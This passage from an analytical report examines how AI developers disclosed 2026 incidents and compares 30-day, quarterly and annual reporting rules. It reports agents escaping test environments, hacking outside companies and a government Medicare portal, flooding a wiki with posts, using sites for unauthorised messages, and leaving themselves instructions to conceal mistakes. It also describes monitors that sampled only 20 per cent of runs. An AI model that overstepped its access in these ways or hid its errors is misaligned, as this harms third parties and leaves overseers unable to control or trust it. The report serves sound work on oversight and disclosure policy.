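OpenAI's notice of 21 July led to most of the disclosures that followed. Anthropic began its search two days after reading it. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular, the security firm that had run the tests for several developers, and by the end of the month Irregular had alerted every developer affected. Meta disclosed its own case in August. About ten days passed between OpenAI's notice and Irregular's warnings, which is good evidence that one company's prompt publication helps others find the same fault.

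Irregular warned Google, but the company made no announcement. It confirmed the incidents only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google had told the three businesses whose systems Gemini entered, as Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports, and had notified the authorities. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it didn't tell the public because the safety checks had worked as intended, since Gemini stopped by itself each time.

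OpenAI gave a similar reason for not disclosing its agents' activity on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. In the spring the agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their report on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* cites Reuters' finding that company officials had known about it and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

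Both companies said that the event did not qualify as one they had to report. Neither claimed to be protecting a trade secret, keeping dangerous detail from criminals or finishing its checks. A law that limits how long a developer may delay an incident report would not have affected either decision unless it also specified which events the developer must report.

In the Medicare case, the government was responsible for part of the delay. OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August but waited 29 more days to email the agency, at an inbox meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff read the email the next afternoon, confirmed the fault on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Three days later the agency's security chief said that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without the government's consent, according to the documents in Information Age. The prime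 minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and the public on the 24th. Secrecy until the portal was offline protected it from copycats. The reason for the last nine days of secrecy is less clear, though officials were still checking how far the agent had gone.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", which suggests that it had been waiting for more information. That might excuse late publication, but not waiting four weeks to tell the owner of a vulnerable system.

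Outside pressure also affected how much the companies published. By 24 July, other AI executives were publicly demanding details of the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 28 July (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*), while OpenAI issued a short update the same day (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Without access to OpenAI's records, Hugging Face published a full account four weeks before OpenAI did. In August, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found questions that OpenAI had not answered.

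Legislators have had less success than journalists in obtaining information. A letter to Anthropic on Rep. Casar's office website complains that the company withheld information members of Congress had requested. It asks for a complete timeline of the three incidents, METR's full findings, and a date for publishing them.

### What developers publish as a matter of routine

Developers publish test results far more regularly than incident reports. They usually do so in a system card, a report released with a new model that describes its tests and risks. In May 2025 OpenAI added a web page for results between launches, which it said it would update periodically. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* lists what the page covers, including how often the models make things up and how easily users can get round their safeguards. OpenAI decides when to update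 the page, and results obtained before a launch are still usually not published until the system card comes out.

A system card can only include what the developer has noticed. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Anthropic might have mentioned the incident in the model's system card, but it did not find the incident until six months after the release.

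Until 2026, AI developers had no comparable routine for disclosing incidents. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical 2025 commentary from AI Lab Watch, noted that OpenAI had previously declined to share security incidents.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategically important. If a secret's value halves every four months, as the earlier illustration assumed, about 35 per cent of it would remain after six months. Six months is therefore a plausible embargo for a commercial method, but too long for a paper that reports a danger.

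OpenAI started a routine for incidents on 16 September, after the wiki episode. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers cases in which a model acts against its instructions, its intended goals or its safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks:

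- cases that need little further work, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days;
- cases that need a minor investigation, within 12 business days;
- complex cases, including those that may require notice to outsiders, with no fixed timetable.

The open-ended track matters most to outsiders because it covers cases that affect a third party, for which OpenAI promises only an initial notice "as soon as possible". OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face incident would have gone there, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The six reports that OpenAI published with the framework left out the Medicare breach, although the company had logged it five weeks earlier. Tom's Hardware thinks the open-ended track explains the omission. On the 12-day track, a case logged on 12 August would have been due by 28 August.

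Minor cases among the six reports also went unpublished for months. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes one from October 2025, in which a model that couldn't find a source uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. OpenAI published the case about eleven months later. In another case, from April 2026, agents shared files through the public internet when they should have worked only with local ones. OpenAI published that one after about five months. Neither case needed a long investigation. The Indian Express adds that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also reported cases months after they happened.

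OpenAI had said that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the company had already signed the European code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting incidents. Those reports go only to officials, so there is still no clear standard for publication. The Next Web also doubts that the European rules cover the model that did most of the work in the Hugging Face attack, an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

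### Cases that nobody has published

The seven cases are those that somebody both noticed and disclosed. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that AI incidents have a "dark figure", the criminological term for crimes that never reach the official statistics. They coded 18 incidents from 2026 and warn that their sample can't show how common such behaviour is.

Their best evidence of missing cases comes from Transluce, an independent research laboratory that searched the records of a public web-scanning service. It found three occasions between 25 May and 21 June when agents that could not get data in the ordinary way tried to force their way into a provider's site. All the attempts failed. Transluce linked two of them to OpenAI's agents by their targets, methods and timing. It found the same pattern as early as 6 March, and possibly in November 2025, two months before the earliest incident any developer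 has disclosed in which a model entered an outside system.

Transluce's search also has gaps. One of its three targets was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. According to Information Age, the agent in the Medicare case had tried that institute first. By Lemieux and Abouzeid's account of the three occasions, the search found an unsuccessful attempt on the institute but missed the successful one on the Medicare portal. Public traces can show that a problem exists, but they can't replace the developer's own records.

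Other outsiders found further cases. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported on 10 September that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised messages, though this did not amount to hacking. NDTV mentions an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, that OpenAI acknowledged only after others had reported it. OpenAI has told Australian legislators that it is reviewing its tests back to November 2025, and Lemieux and Abouzeid quote its estimate that reading the logs "will take months to complete". Meanwhile, OpenAI has been notifying dozens of third parties, so more cases will probably emerge.

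Developers miss cases partly because they check only some of what their models do. In the training runs behind two of its published cases, OpenAI monitored 20 per cent of the samples. If the monitor picks samples at random and always recognises the behaviour, it has a 20 per cent chance of catching something that happens once, however serious it is. The chance rises to 67 per cent if it happens five times and 89 per cent if it happens ten times. In one of those cases, models were leaving themselves instructions to conceal mistakes, and the monitor caught this six weeks later.

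These clues do not yet allow a reliable estimate of the total. In the UK institute's tests, 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, included unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's first search found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The institute had given its agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, whereas most of Anthropic's runs may never have had a way to reach the internet. The two rates measure different things, and neither describes ordinary use.

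Corporate filings offer little information on how long findings take to become public. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the sampled AI incidents in filings for investors, a figure that excludes announcements like Anthropic's. California's incident reports won't help either if Lemieux and Abouzeid are right that the definition in SB 53 excludes nearly every case in their collection. This is their reading of the text, and they leave the legal question open.

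### Three rules applied to the 2026 cases

The table gives the latest publication date that each of three rules would have allowed if it had been in force throughout 2026. A 30-day rule requires a developer to publish an account of an incident within 30 days of discovering it. A quarterly rule requires the developer to report everything it discovered during the quarter but lets it delay publication by three more months. An annual rule requires a state agency to publish an anonymised summary each 1 January.

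| Finding, and when the developer made it | When the public actually learned | 30-day rule | Quarterly rule with full delay | Annual rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet, late May | 26 August | 30 June | 30 September | 1 January 2027 |
| Hugging Face, 20 July | 21 July | 19 August | 31 December | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's three incidents, 24 July | 30 July | 23 August | 31 December | 1 January 2027 |
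| Google's three incidents, late July | 18 September | Late August | 31 December | 1 January 2027 |
| Medicare portal, by 12 August | 24 September | 11 September | 31 December | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's January incident, August | 9 September | 31 August to 30 September | 31 December | 1 January 2027 |

The 30-day rule would have made the largest difference for OpenAI's late-May finding that its agents could leave their test environment. The public and other developers would have known about it by 30 June, at least ten days before the attack on Hugging Face but after the Medicare breach on 18 June. Anthropic stopped its own tests within two days of reading OpenAI's notice, so ten days could have been enough for other developers to act.

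Publication might still not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's staff already had the information and the tests continued. A public account would have added pressure from customers, rivals and officials, which would have made a different outcome more likely. The rule would also have had to cover an agent that reaches the internet without harming anybody. OpenAI later decided that the wiki episode, which did little damage, was not worth disclosing, and it might have decided the same in June.

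The rule would have brought publication forward by about three weeks for Google and 13 days for the Medicare portal. No similar case is known to have happened during either period. Irregular had already told other developers privately about the fault in its tests, which was enough to get it repaired, but the public learned of Google's part in it only because a newspaper found out.

None of the three rules would have protected the organisations that Anthropic's and Google's models entered. The rules' deadlines start at discovery, and neither developer knew about the incidents, which happened between January and May, until July or August. If developers also had to search the records of every cybersecurity test within 30 days of running it, Anthropic would have found the January incident by 2 March and published it by 1 April. The same partner had built all four of Anthropic's exercises, and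 Irregular says that Google's cases came from the same fault, so a repair in March would probably have prevented the incidents in April and May. This assumes that the search worked, and Anthropic's first search missed one incident in four.

The UK institute's tests are a reason for caution about how much early publication can prevent. OpenAI published its notice four days before they began, though the 30-day rule would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 19 August. Agents in those tests still took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and systems. The institute had opened the internet connection on purpose, so the notice could have changed its precautions but could not have revealed an unknown fault.

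Quarterly reports would have helped less. OpenAI's late May finding would have gone into the report for the quarter ending 30 June. If OpenAI had published that day, readers would have had the same ten days' warning. With the full three-month delay, it would have published on 30 September, 82 days after the attack began and five weeks after its actual report. Every finding from July and August could have stayed unpublished until 31 December, later than the actual publication date in all five cases.

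The quarterly rule would have sped up publication of the minor cases that OpenAI held longest. If the company noticed the October 2025 upload when it happened, the rule would have required publication by 31 March 2026, about five and a half months before the actual date. Greenblatt proposed quarterly reports to describe what unreleased models can do and how a developer is managing the risks. These change more slowly than an incident unfolds, so his delay of a few months is easier to defend for them than for news of a break-in.

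An annual anonymised summary would have come too late for every case in the table. It might also have left out what other developers most needed to know, that the fault lay in one firm's test environment. Google and Meta would not have known whom to call if they had read only that several models had entered outside systems during tests. If a rule requiring these summaries had been in force for 2025, the October upload was the only published case it could have covered before January's break-in. A line about that case on 1 January 2026 that did not name the developer would have given others little reason to check their tests.
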